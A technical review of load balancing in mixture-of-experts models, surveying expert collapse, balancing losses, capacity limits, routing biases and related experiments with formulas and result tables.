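In *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*, Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits at slightly varying positions. Each network had two layers, and each layer blended the outputs of its four experts. With plain gradient descent, the experts that did best on the first few examples overpowered the others, because experts with more weight in the blend received more training, which increased their weight further. They reported this as an observation and gave no loads or error rates for an unrestrained run.

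One experiment tried to prevent collapse by keeping a running total of the weight each expert had received. When an expert's total exceeded the average by more than a fixed margin, a balancing rule set its weight to zero for the current example and rescaled the other weights. Training later continued without the rule, and the finished network still used every combination of experts. Its first layer divided the digits by position and its second by identity. Balancing may therefore matter most early in training, before the experts have specialized.

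Their baselines also suggest how a total collapse would have affected test error. Replacing the second layer's mixture with a single expert changed the error by at most 0.14 percentage points across four model sizes, and lowered it in two of them. But in a network with only one layer of experts, a single expert had an error of 2.86%, compared with 1.72% for the mixture.

Shazeer and colleagues trained their 256-expert language model six times, each time for ten passes through 829 million words, and changed only the strength of the balancing penalties. The test perplexity was 39.8 without penalties and 35.6 or 35.7 with any of the five penalty settings.

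The collapse in the unpenalised run was severe but not total. The coefficient of variation of the loads was 3.01, the value that would result if about 25 of the 256 experts shared all the work equally and the rest did nothing. The busiest expert processed about 28% of all tokens. Shazeer and colleagues had set the router's parameters to zero at the beginning so that the loads would be roughly equal, which means a lopsided start can't explain the collapse. The random noise in the router scores didn't prevent it.

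Models of other sizes from the same paper put the loss of accuracy in perspective. All of them used four experts per token and did about the same amount of computation:

| Experts in the layer | Balancing penalties | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (all always used) | not needed | 45.0 |
| 32 | yes | 39.7 |
| 256 | no | 39.8 |
| 256 | yes | 35.7 |

The collapsed model performed like a balanced model with 32 experts. Judging by its loads, it was using about 25. Collapse appears to have wasted parameters here without doing any further damage, but that waste cancelled nearly all the benefit of going from 32 experts to 256.

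### Removing the penalty from transformers

*OLMoE* (2024), which introduced the open model of that name, compares training with and without a load-balancing loss. Without it, the router in the first mixture-of-experts layer initially sent every token to the same expert. A second expert later began to receive some tokens, but the others stayed almost unused, as "dead weights" that only took up memory. The test run evidently used fewer experts per token than the finished OLMoE model, which sends each token to 8 of 64 experts.

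This collapse was closer to total than the one in Shazeer and colleagues' model, and it hurt performance. Training loss and validation loss (the error on text held out from training) were both higher without the penalty after only a few billion tokens. OLMoE's layers don't drop tokens when an expert is overloaded, so dropped tokens are unlikely to explain the difference.

The imbalance also eased slightly by itself. The researchers kept calculating the balancing loss in the run that didn't train on it, and it rose sharply at the start, then declined slowly over the next few billion tokens. Based on the softmax equations, one would expect fast collapse followed by slow recovery, but a single run can't rule out other explanations, such as gradual changes in the hidden vectors.

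Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices*, found a collapse that did not measurably worsen perplexity. Their models were the size of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, and had four experts in every layer, with two in use at a time. They trained on about 6 billion tokens of Wikipedia text in four languages. Without a balancing loss, layers near the beginning and the end of the network collapsed. Validation perplexity was 10.674 without the loss and 10.667 with it. They trained each model only once, so a difference this small is not evidence of any effect.

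Fan and colleagues suggest that a model may not need the same number of experts in every layer. Their other results point to a simpler explanation, which is that the third and fourth experts did not improve perplexity even when the loads were balanced, so letting them go idle did no harm. The perplexity of 10.667 belongs to a model that routed whole sequences of 1,024 tokens instead of single tokens. A model of the same kind trained with only two experts, both always in use, had a perplexity of 10.648.

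With routing by token, going from two experts to four lowered perplexity from 10.761 to 9.907. Idle experts would therefore have hurt performance much more in that version of the model. The comparison fits the earlier results from digits and from Shazeer and colleagues' language models. It also fits Kiselev's image classifier, where collapse hardly mattered if one expert was large enough to do the whole task.

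An even load does not by itself improve a model, as another of Fan and colleagues' tests illustrates. They gave the sequence-routing model a new random router at every training step, which spreads the work evenly over time but stops any expert from specialising. Perplexity rose to 11.685, a full point worse than in the collapsed model. When they froze each router at its random starting values, perplexity was 10.601, slightly better than with a learned router. A stable division of the inputs among experts apparently mattered much more than a learned one.

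### How weak the restraint can be

In Shazeer and colleagues' table, penalties of 0.01 and 1.0 gave the same perplexity of 35.7. Load varied somewhat more with the weaker penalties, and the busiest expert received 1.37 times the average load instead of 1.07 times. Quality changed sharply when a small penalty was added but hardly changed as the penalty increased further.

A much larger study also found that modern transformers were not very sensitive to the strength of balancing. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models with up to 6.6 billion parameters. In one set of runs, with 50 million parameters active per token, they compared load-balancing losses with weights of 0.01 and 0.0001. Without any routing bias, the weaker penalty did about as well as the stronger one in layers of up to 512 experts. Repeating a run with five random seeds gave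 almost identical losses, so any substantial harm from the weaker penalty would probably have been visible. However, even the weakest setting included some penalty, so these runs don't show what happens without one.

A small penalty could be enough if it only has to bring the reinforcement below a tipping point, as in Kiselev's two-expert model. The language-model results are compatible with this, but neither study looked for a tipping point.

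Weakening the balancing can also help. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) built a training set for which they knew in advance a sensible way to divide the text among experts. It contained equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages with mostly different scripts. The model had a single layer of 32 experts and used four per token, so each language could have four experts to itself. Training lasted about 10.5 billion tokens. The weight of the balancing loss ranged across runs from 1 down to about 0.00003.

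Falke and colleagues scored each run on two measures. Expert utilisation adds up the loads but counts no expert for more than an equal share:

$$\text{utilisation} = \sum_i \min\!\left(f_i, \tfrac{1}{N}\right)$$

For four experts with loads of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, this gives 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.40, while even loads give 1. Routing purity is the share of each expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over the experts. The calculation includes only tokens that clearly belonged to one language, which leaves out most digits and punctuation.

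As the penalty became weaker, utilisation fell and purity rose. Validation loss was lowest in models that scored well on both. Strict balancing can therefore also do harm, by sending text in one language to experts that would do better to specialise in another. The conflict between balance and specialisation was worst when loads had to be even within a single sequence, and it eased when they had to be even only across many sequences together.

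Part of the apparent specialisation at low utilisation could come from experts that process very few tokens, because the purity average weights every expert equally. An almost dead expert that receives only a handful of Thai tokens gets a perfect score. The validation losses are better evidence that specialisation helps. Falke and colleagues also built a router that forced the clearly language-specific half of the tokens to the experts for their language, and its loss was lower than that of any learned router they tested.

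### Collapse with a balancing loss in place

A balancing loss doesn't guarantee balance. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) replaced blocks of ResNet-18, a standard image network, with sets of parallel experts. They trained the networks to sort small photographs into 100 classes, usually for 200 passes through the data. Some runs used ordinary training, and others used adversarial training, in which an algorithm slightly alters each image to increase the network's error as much as possible, and the network learns from the altered image.

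With eight experts and a common form of load-balancing loss, the routing collapsed under both ordinary and adversarial training. After ordinary training, at least one expert could classify the whole test set as accurately as the complete network, which suggests that the router made little use of the others. A different penalty, based on the entropy of the experts' average weights, kept more experts active, especially in adversarial training. Pavlitska and colleagues argue that the collapse starts at initialisation, when random parameters and random first batches give the experts unequal weights before any learning, and that training then widens the gap.

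Under ordinary training, the collapse barely hurt performance. None of the networks with experts, even the balanced ones, was clearly better than plain ResNet-18, so using the idle experts would again have helped little.

With adversarial training, networks with the entropy penalty resisted attacks better than those with the collapse-prone loss in nearly all configurations. But some individual experts in the collapsed networks were more robust than the full networks containing them. In the networks with 4 and 16 experts, the best of these experts classified about 25% of attacked images correctly when used alone on every image. Across the different network sizes, such experts beat plain ResNet-18 by up to 7.5 percentage points.

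Pavlitska and colleagues think that concentrating the training on a few experts made those experts more robust. That is plausible, but the two penalties may differ in their other effects on the router, so the comparison doesn't isolate concentration as the cause. The result does show a problem other than idle parameters. The router often didn't send inputs to the robust experts, so the complete network was less accurate under attack than one of its experts.

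A set of experts also worked better in the deeper of two neighbouring blocks, particularly with the entropy penalty. But deeper layers are not always safer, since the collapsed layers in Fan and colleagues' language models were at both ends of the network.

### Pushing one expert down and letting it recover

In the runs above, experts lost their tokens through ordinary training. Xu and colleagues instead deliberately suppressed an expert and measured how long it took to recover. Their transformer had about 50 million parameters and six layers with eight experts each, and it used top-2 routing. They trained it to predict the next token in news articles, with no balancing loss or router noise.

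The experiment had four steps:

1. They trained the model for 29,950 steps. In each of the four middle layers they then chose a target, the expert with the lowest average routing weight among those with at least 5%, and a comparator, the remaining expert with the highest.
2. They held the target down for 1,024 steps, and then adjusted a constant in its router score so that its average weight was 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 4%.
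3. From this common state they trained two copies of the model on identical batches. One copy trained normally. In the other they removed a gradient contrast, meaning the difference between the updates that one category of news gave to the target's router parameters and to the comparator's. Both experts received the average of the two updates instead, so that category could no longer directly favour either of them.
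4. They checked the target's weight every 64 steps, for another 1,024 steps. It counted as recovered once its average weight had been at least 5% at two checks in a row.

Recovery took 796 steps on average in normal training. Removing the contrast added 44 steps (95% confidence interval 31 to 58) across 16 random seeds. With a capacity limit, which caps how many tokens each expert may process, recovery took 811 steps on average, and removing the contrast added 59 (interval 40 to 81) across eight seeds.

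These averages count every expert that hadn't recovered by the end as taking 1,024 steps. That was the majority: without the capacity limit, 45% of the suppressed experts recovered in normal training and 36% with the contrast removed. The results varied greatly with the starting weight:

| Starting weight | Recovered, normal training | Recovered, contrast removed | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
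| 0.5% | 11% | 6% | 14 |
| 1% | 23% | 17% | 33 |
| 2% | 58% | 39% | 62 |
| 4% | 86% | 81% | 68 |

Experts that started lower recovered less often, as the recovery equations predict, but many other theories predict this too. An expert starting at 0.5% has ten times as far to go to reach 5% as one starting at 4%, measured in log-odds, the scale on which changes in router scores add up. Even a steady upward drift would produce the same pattern, so the table doesn't confirm the specific prediction that gradient descent slows down at low weights.

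The delay shows that the router's gradients help a suppressed expert return, and that part of this help comes from differences between experts on particular kinds of text. The size of that part is less certain, because removing the contrast also makes the total update smaller. Xu and colleagues did not compare this with removing an equally large piece of the gradient in another direction, a control they recommend for future work. They also chose average recovery time as their measure after the runs were complete, but three other recovery thresholds also gave delays, of about 11 to 57 steps without the capacity limit.

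The experiment is indirect evidence about natural collapse. The target expert had trained for almost 30,000 steps before the suppression began, and it had held at least 5% of the routing weight. An expert that loses out in the first moments of training, like most of those in OLMoE's first layer, has learned almost nothing, so there is little to make the router select it again. The experiment doesn't show how often experts collapse without interference, or whether an untrained one would recover.

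Most targets that started at 2% or 4% recovered within about a thousand steps without a balancing rule. This counts against the idea that an expert that falls behind always falls further behind. If reinforcement from load alone controlled the routing, and were strong enough to produce collapse, their weights should have kept shrinking.

A smaller trial in the same paper gives limited evidence of what happens without suppression or balancing. Xu and colleagues trained a one-block transformer with six experts on the same kind of news text and counted how many different experts were the favourite for at least one group of articles. Over ten seeds, the average was 2.8 without a load-balancing loss and 3.7 with one. Without the loss, the groups shared favourites more often, but they did not all have the same one.

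## Load-balancing losses and capacity limits

Most of the balanced runs in these experiments relied on some version of a load-balancing loss, a penalty added to the training objective. The penalty is large when the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, and gradient descent lowers it together with the prediction error. A capacity limit instead caps the number of tokens each expert can accept, without changing the router's scores. Several early large models used both.

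### The standard loss

The loads can't serve as a penalty on their own because they come from counting top-k choices. A tiny change in a score usually leaves every choice the same, so the counts give gradient descent no direction to follow. In *GShard*, a Google project that trained a translation model with 600 billion parameters, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) wanted to minimise the squared loads. They replaced one of the two factors in each square with the router's average probability for that expert, which has a gradient.

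Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, wrote the loss in the form that many later papers use:

$$L_{\text{bal}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is expert $i$'s load and $P_i$ is its mean routing probability over the batch, taken from a softmax over all $N$ experts. When both are equal across experts, the sum is $1/N$, and multiplying by $N$ makes it 1 however many experts the layer has. $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Fedus and colleagues tried values from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which balanced the loads quickly without disturbing the main training.

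Suppose four experts have loads of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and mean probabilities of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. Multiplying each expert's load by its mean probability and adding the products gives 0.385 + 3 × 0.015 = 0.43. Multiplying by the number of experts, four, gives a loss of 1.72 before scaling by $\alpha$, compared with 1 for an even layer.

Shazeer and colleagues had earlier used two penalties, an "importance" term for uneven routing mass and another term for uneven load. The product $f_i P_i$ combines load and routing mass.

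Uniform routing doesn't strictly minimise this loss, although Fedus and colleagues say it does. With two experts, if the router sends 60% of tokens to expert 1 with an assigned probability of 0.51 and 40% to expert 2 with an assigned probability of 0.99, the mean probabilities are 0.31 and 0.69. The loss before multiplying by $\alpha$ is then 0.92, lower than in a balanced layer. The loss value is therefore only a rough measure of balance. The gradient is more reliable, and in this case it still pushes tokens away from expert 1.

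### A charge on busy experts

Take one token with routing probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, in a batch of T tokens. Training treats the loads as constants, so the softmax Jacobian from the recovery equations gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{bal}}}{\partial z_j} = \frac{\alpha N}{T}\Big[f_j\, p_j(1-p_j) - \sum_{i \ne j} f_i\, p_i p_j\Big] = \frac{\alpha N}{T}\; p_j\Big(f_j - \sum_i f_i p_i\Big)$$

One can read this as a charge. Each expert has a price equal to its load, and $\sum_i f_i p_i$ is the average price for this token. Gradient descent lowers the token's score for any expert that costs more than this average and raises its score for any that costs less. For a token whose own probabilities match the batch means above:

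| Expert | Price (load) | Token's probability | Price minus average | Gradient before the factor αN/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | +0.27 | +0.149 |
| 2, 3 and 4 (each) | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.33 | −0.050 |

The load-balancing loss also gives a gradient to experts that the token did not select. This matters most when the softmax comes after the top-k cut, because those experts then get no gradient from the task loss. But the factor $p_j$ makes the load-balancing gradient smallest for the experts that most need it. An idle expert with a probability of 0.1% gets a hundredth of the gradient that an equally idle one with 10% would get.

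With two experts, the gradient for expert 1 reduces to $(2\alpha/T)\,p_1 p_2\,(f_1 - f_2)$. The product $p_1 p_2$ is 0.25 when the probabilities are equal and about 0.01 when they are 99% and 1%. So for the same imbalance, the gradient is about 25 times larger for a token with equal probabilities than for one with a 99% to 1% split.

The formula does not measure whether an idle expert would handle the token well. Fedus and colleagues tried using randomness to send tokens to experts that the router would otherwise pass over. Multiplying the router's input by small random factors gave a log perplexity of 1.468, compared with 1.471 for plain top-1 routing. Drawing the expert at random according to its probability gave a clearly worse 1.570. In *ST-MoE*, a later study of larger models, Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022) found a slightly worse log perplexity with random factors (1.777, compared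 with 1.755) and left them out.

The factor $p_j$ also suggests a problem for routers that replace softmax with a function that can output exact zeros. An expert with zero probability for a token gets no balancing gradient from it. Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro (2026), in *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, trained otherwise identical language models with softmax and three such functions. The models had about 300 million or 1 billion parameters and sent each token to 2 of 26 or 27 experts. In a further pair of runs, the router kept its sparse function but the balancing loss used softmax probabilities, so every expert got a gradient again. The table gives the coefficient of variation of the loads, which is lower when they are more even:

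| Function | 1 billion parameters | 300 million | 300 million, softmax in the loss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.339 | 0.404 | (same run) |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.338 | 0.400 | 0.485 |
| Sparsemax | 0.414 | 0.434 | 0.643 |
| Normmax-2 | 0.341 | 0.367 | not tried |

Only sparsemax had less even loads than softmax at both sizes, and restoring the missing gradients made its loads much less even, so the zeros can't be the whole explanation. Dilution may be another factor, though Brogueira and colleagues did not test this. The sparse routers had learned small differences between scores, so softmax spread the probability thinly over all 26 experts, and the factor $p_j$ made each expert's gradient small. Sparsemax applies the penalty only to the few experts in contention for a token. None of the sparse functions improved validation loss, and the differences between them were too small to rank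 them with one run per setting.

### The router z-loss

Many models add a second penalty to the router that is easy to mistake for a balancing method. The router z-loss, which Zoph and colleagues introduced, averages this quantity over the tokens in a batch:

$$\Big(\log \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j}\Big)^2$$

The z-loss discourages large scores, which can cause numerical errors when the hardware stores numbers at low precision. For a token with scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, the penalty is about 6.2. Subtracting 2.5 from every score brings the penalty almost to zero without changing the routing. The formula doesn't include the experts' loads, so a completely collapsed router can have a low z-loss.

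Zoph and colleagues introduced the z-loss to prevent training from diverging. In their tests, 4 of 6 runs were stable without it and all 3 runs were stable with it, at slightly better quality. Three runs are not many, since all three would be stable about 30% of the time if each had a two-thirds chance of being stable anyway. But *OLMoE* later also reported fewer spikes in the training loss and better results with the z-loss, although training was about 2% slower.

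### Capacity limits

Hardware was the original reason for capacity limits. The chips that Fedus and colleagues used need to know the size of every array in advance, so each expert gets a fixed number of places:

$$\text{capacity} = \frac{\text{tokens in the batch}}{\text{number of experts}} \times \text{capacity factor}$$

With 1,024 tokens, 8 experts, top-1 routing and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has room for 128 × 1.25 = 160 tokens. If the router sends 400 tokens to one expert, that expert processes only 160. The other 240, nearly a quarter of the batch, skip the layer's experts, and the residual connection carries their hidden vectors unchanged to the next layer. The code that Fedus and colleagues published fills each expert's places in batch order, regardless of the tokens' router scores.

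In *GShard*, the router chooses two experts for each token, and the token gets no expert only if both are full. Lepikhin and colleagues also saved places by sometimes skipping the second choice, so a second expert with a routing weight of 0.27, as in the first example of a layer, would receive the token only 54% of the time. They split each batch into groups and gave each group its own share of each expert's places.

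A cap limits how much the leading expert can process, and so how much it can learn from one batch, but it does not train the router to choose other experts. A token dropped by a full expert adds nothing to the layer's output, so the task gives the router no gradient for that token, and nothing lowers the expert's score. The leading expert still trains on the 160 tokens it accepts, and the idle experts can't learn from the other 240 because they never receive them. In Xu and colleagues' suppression experiment, experts recovered no faster on average with a capacity limit than without one.

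The load-balancing loss has to provide the missing training signal. Fedus and colleagues calculate it from the router's choices before the cap applies, so the busy expert's weight in the loss in the example is 400/1,024, or 0.39. Counting only the tokens the expert processed would give 0.16, not far above the even share of 0.125, and would hide most of the imbalance.

With the loss in place, their models typically dropped fewer than 1% of tokens, and a tight cap cost little. These results are for models with 128 experts:

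| Capacity factor | Log perplexity after 100,000 steps | Examples per second | Hours to reach a set quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.554 | 860 | 72.8 |
| 1.25 | 1.553 | 910 | 65.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.561 | 1,000 | 62.8 |

Fedus and colleagues also tried sending overflow tokens to their next choice of expert and found no benefit. They suspect that a token does badly with an expert that hasn't learned to handle that kind of token. A simpler explanation is that with so few dropped tokens, there was little to gain.

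### Balance within a small batch or across a large one

The formula for the loss doesn't specify which tokens to count. A large training run divides each batch among many processors, and each works on a micro-batch of perhaps a few sequences at a time. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Alibaba's Qwen team, points out that common training software calculated the loss separately in each micro-batch and averaged the results.

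Computing the load-balancing loss on each micro-batch separately, rather than across several, can heavily penalise specialised experts. Suppose one micro-batch contains only code and another only fiction, and the router sends code to expert 1 and fiction to expert 2, each with a probability of 0.9. Within the code micro-batch the loads are 1 and 0, and the loss before multiplying by $\alpha$ is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The fiction micro-batch gives the same value. Across both together, the loads are even and the loss is 1, the value for balanced routing, so the specialisation is not penalised.

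The remedy requires little communication. The processors add up their load counts, one number per expert in each layer, and each combines the totals with its own mean probabilities. Because the loss is linear in $P_i$, averaging the results across processors gives exactly the loss for the whole batch. When there are too few processors to hold the whole batch, a running total of the load counts over successive micro-batches gives an approximation.

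Qiu and colleagues compared narrow and wide counts in models of three sizes. No expert had a capacity limit, so dropped tokens can't explain the differences. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Model size, training tokens | Sequences in the count | Test perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion, 120 billion | 4 | 8.167 | 41.6 |
| | 512 | 8.038 | 43.5 |
| 3.4 billion, 400 billion | 4 | 7.347 | 49.0 |
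| | 512 | 7.198 | 49.8 |
| 15 billion, 400 billion | 16 | 5.778 | 60.0 |
| | 512 | 5.603 | 60.8 |
| 43 billion, 120 billion | 8 | 5.862 | 55.0 |
| | 128, with a running total | 5.779 | 57.3 |

Counting over more sequences gave better results in every pair. In the smallest model, going from 2 to 8 sequences helped more than the added computation of using six experts per token instead of four.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether a larger count helps only by making the load estimates less noisy. They calculated the loss from a random sample of the whole batch that was only as large as a micro-batch. Perplexity in the first setting was 8.041, almost the same as the 8.038 with the full count, so the variety of the text matters much more than the number of tokens. Cutting the penalty's weight to a half or an eighth in the micro-batch version did not come close to this result, giving 8.154 and 8.159.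 These findings fit the multilingual tests by Falke and colleagues, in which requiring even loads within each sequence caused the most conflict with specialisation.

The early part of training matters most. The table shows runs of the 3.4-billion-parameter model that changed the count partway through 100,000 steps:

| Sequences in the count | Change at step | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | none | 7.383 |
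| 2, then 512 | 50,000 | 7.322 |
| 2, then 512 | 10,000 | 7.283 |
| 512 throughout | none | 7.199 |
| 512, then 2 | 50,000 | 7.373 |

When the strict rule applied for just the first tenth of training, the router recovered only about half of the difference. Imposing the rule halfway through training removed nearly all of the advantage.

Wider balancing slows training, because loads on individual processors can be uneven at any moment even when the batch as a whole is balanced. The 43-billion-parameter model took 1.64 seconds per step instead of 1.55. Adding back a micro-batch loss at 1% of the main weight cut this to 1.59 seconds but raised perplexity slightly, from 5.779 to 5.795.

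### Whether balancing makes experts too alike

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* that the load-balancing loss generally works against specialization. In their account, it evens out the loads by sending some tokens to experts that don't suit them, so different experts learn from similar tokens and become more alike. Once their outputs are similar, there is less basis for choosing one over another, so the router's probabilities flatten and the assignments become still more arbitrary. This would be a feedback loop like the one behind collapse, except that it would make the experts more alike.

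Qiu and colleagues' results support the first step of this argument for micro-batch balancing. With it, the models used nearly the same mix of experts for code, mathematics and English literature. With the wide count, some experts became much busier on particular subjects. Several kinds of Chinese text shared many of their busiest experts, and these hardly overlapped with the busiest experts for code. The selected experts also received a larger total probability in every layer, so the router's probabilities became less flat. All of these models had a load-balancing loss, so the loss alone doesn't make experts uniform. But Qiu and colleagues measured specialisation only by how often the router chose each expert, and did not test what the experts had learned.

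Guo and colleagues keep the standard loss and add two others. A variance loss rewards routing weights that differ from token to token. Average weights don't capture this variation. An expert with a weight of 0.25 on each of four tokens has the same average as one with a weight of 1 on one token and 0 on the other three, but the variance is 0 in the first case and 0.19 in the second. Routing can therefore be decisive in principle while loads stay even. An orthogonality loss penalises overlap between the outputs of the experts that process the same token.

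They fine-tuned three existing models with these losses. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 44.8% with the standard loss alone to 50.9% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and from 82.3% to 87.6% in Moonlight. The added losses did not worsen load balance. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MaxVio, the busiest expert's excess over the average load, settled at 2.48 both with the standard loss alone and with the added losses, compared with 6.14 without any of the losses.

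That is decent evidence that the additions help in fine-tuning, where the experts have already formed, but we can infer little from it about training from scratch. The evidence for the feedback loop is also weaker than the accuracy results. Guo and colleagues report a higher routing variance with the standard loss than with no loss, yet conclude that routing was more diverse without it. Experts with perpendicular outputs on one token could still process the same kinds of token, so the orthogonality loss doesn't directly measure a division of labour.

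Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, try to separate the two aims by dividing the experts into groups, often one group per processor. Every token uses a fixed number of experts from each group, which evens out the work between processors. One added term discourages concentrated weights among the selected experts, and another rewards concentration in the router's full set of probabilities. After training on 58 billion tokens, their model had 5.6% lower perplexity than an OLMoE model of the same size, and 40% better balance. Their model differs from OLMoE in both the grouping and the added terms, so this comparison doesn't show which one helped. They also report that grouped models had a better trade-off between balance and perplexity with the added terms than without them.

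Even loads don't imply specialisation in the first place, as Fan and colleagues' constantly changing random router illustrates. In their study of routing by gradient agreement, Li and colleagues measured the two properties separately. For each expert they calculated what share of its training signal came from its main task, and called this gradient-mass purity. These are averages over two pretrained language models, which they kept frozen while training small added experts on mixtures of text-classification tasks:

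| Training rule | Accuracy (%) | Variance of loads | Gradient-mass purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 75.9 | 0.031 | 0.437 |
| With a balancing loss over the whole update | 75.6 | 0.010 | 0.443 |
| With a balancing loss per micro-batch | 75.7 | 0.008 | 0.442 |
| With gradient-aligned routing | 77.0 | 0.015 | 0.565 |

The two balancing losses removed about 70% of the variance in load but barely changed purity, without creating or dissolving specialists. Each micro-batch contained examples from a single task, the condition in which Qiu and colleagues would expect balancing to do the most harm, so this result counts somewhat against the claim that balancing makes experts less specialised. However, a short fine-tuning run with eight experts may leave less specialisation to lose than pretraining a large model does.

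Gradient-aligned routing improved both purity and balance compared with the task loss alone, without penalising load directly. For each expert, its objective adds up the gradients of the examples assigned to that expert, squares the length of the sum and divides by the expert's load. The sum is longer when the gradients agree, because conflicting gradients cancel. Without the division, the objective would favour sending more examples to experts that already have many, because the squared length can grow with the square of the load. In one set of runs, accuracy was 78.97% without the objective, 79.39% with the objective without division and 79.87% with the full objective. In another set, which used top-1 routing, training on the task loss alone concentrated routing on a single expert in 17 of 25 runs, compared with 1 of 25 when the objective was added.

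## Routing biases, balanced assignment and experts that choose their tokens

A load-balancing loss trains the router to produce scores that spread tokens more evenly across experts. Other methods leave the training objective unchanged and instead change the rule that assigns tokens to experts. Some add a correction to each score, some force equal loads, and some ignore the scores.

### A correction when the router selects experts

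Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, give each expert a routing bias $b_i$, which starts at zero. The router picks the k experts with the highest values of $s_i + b_i$, where $s_i$ is the expert's score after a sigmoid or softmax has brought it between 0 and 1. After each batch, every bias moves by a fixed step $u$:

$$b_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} b_i + u & \text{if } f_i < 1/N \\ b_i - u & \text{if } f_i > 1/N \end{cases}$$

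The bias affects only which experts the router selects. The layer still weights a selected expert's output by its score $s_i$. Suppose expert 1 has a score of 0.65 and a bias of −0.1, and expert 2 has a score of 0.60 and a bias of +0.1. The totals are 0.55 and 0.70, so expert 2 gets the token, but the layer multiplies its output by 0.60. No gradient passes through the biases, so the balancing adds nothing to the router's training signal.

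With a step of 0.001, an overused expert's bias falls by 0.001 after each batch and an underused expert's rises by the same amount, so a score gap of 0.05 between them closes in 25 updates. Tokens for which the two experts had nearly equal scores switch first.

The rule is also good at bringing back dead experts. The gradient of a load-balancing loss is weakest for experts with very low probabilities, but an idle expert's bias rises at the same speed however low its scores are. If its best score is 0.2 below the cutoff and nothing else changes, it will start to receive tokens after about 200 updates. It may learn little from its first tokens, though, because the training signal to a selected expert is proportional to its output weight, which the bias doesn't raise. Experts with equal loads can therefore still get unequal amounts of training.

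Wang and colleagues compared biases with a load-balancing loss in models with 64 routed experts, six of them active per token. The models trained on 100 billion or 200 billion tokens:

| Parameters | Balancing method | Validation perplexity | MaxVio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Loss | 9.56 | 0.72 |
| 1 billion | Biases | 9.50 | 0.04 |
| 3 billion | Loss | 7.97 | 0.52 |
| 3 billion | Biases | 7.92 | 0.04 |

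The busiest expert's load was 52% to 72% above average with the loss and 4% above average with biases. These figures are for the whole validation set, about 71 million tokens. Loads are less even within a small batch, and the imbalance falls toward the overall figure as the batch grows.

The improvement in perplexity is much smaller, about 0.6%, and its cause is uncertain. Wang and colleagues define their load-balancing loss over a single sequence, whereas the biases respond to loads over a whole batch. Qiu and colleagues later found that counting loads over more sequences lowers perplexity by itself, so part of the gain may come from the wider count rather than from the absence of balancing gradients. When the scores came from a softmax instead of a sigmoid, the difference in perplexity almost vanished (9.604 with the loss, 9.599 with biases), although the biases still balanced the loads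 far better.

In the smaller model, a step size of 0.0001 corrected early imbalances too slowly, and 0.01 made the biases fluctuate late in training. Making each step proportional to the size of the imbalance gave slightly more even loads than a fixed step of 0.001, but perplexity was higher, at 9.51 to 9.53 instead of 9.50.

A step of 0.001 may be too large for layers with many experts. In their study of more than 2,000 models, Li and colleagues found that it could hurt performance with 512 or more experts. In layers of up to 512 experts, combining this step with the stronger load-balancing loss was the only setting that did noticeably worse than the others. One possible reason is that softmax scores over 512 experts average about 0.002, and a single update can move two biases apart by that much.

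### Biases as the solution to an assignment problem

Han and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, connect the bias rule to a standard problem in operations research. A batch has T tokens, and $s_{ti}$ is expert $i$'s score for token $t$. Let $x_{ti}$ be 1 if the token goes to that expert and 0 otherwise. The problem is to find the assignment with the highest total score in which every token gets k experts and every expert gets the same number of tokens, $C = kT/N$:

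$$\max_x \sum_{t,i} s_{ti}\, x_{ti} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i x_{ti} = k, \quad \sum_t x_{ti} = C$$

Take a batch of four tokens, two experts and top-1 routing, so that $C = 2$:

| Token | Score for expert 1 | Score for expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| cat | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| saw | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| the | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Plain top-1 routing sends all four tokens to expert 1, for a total score of 3.0. Equal loads require moving two tokens to expert 2. Moving "cat" and the first "the" reduces the score least, by 0.1 and 0.3, so the best balanced assignment has a total of 2.6.

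The requirement of equal loads makes the problem hard, because the best expert for one token depends on where all the others go. A common technique, Lagrangian duality, replaces this requirement with a number $b_i$ for each expert:

$$D(b) = \max_x \Big[\sum_{t,i} (s_{ti} + b_i)\, x_{ti}\Big] - C \sum_i b_i$$

The assignment inside the brackets only has to give each token k experts, so the best choice for each token is the k experts with the highest values of $s_{ti} + b_i$, which are the ones a router with biases picks. $D(b)$ is never below the best balanced total, and it equals that total when the biases are right. Its slope with respect to $b_i$ is the number of tokens that expert $i$ receives minus $C$, so gradient descent on $D$ raises the biases of underused experts and lowers those of overused ones. Wang and colleagues' rule does this but uses only the sign of the slope.

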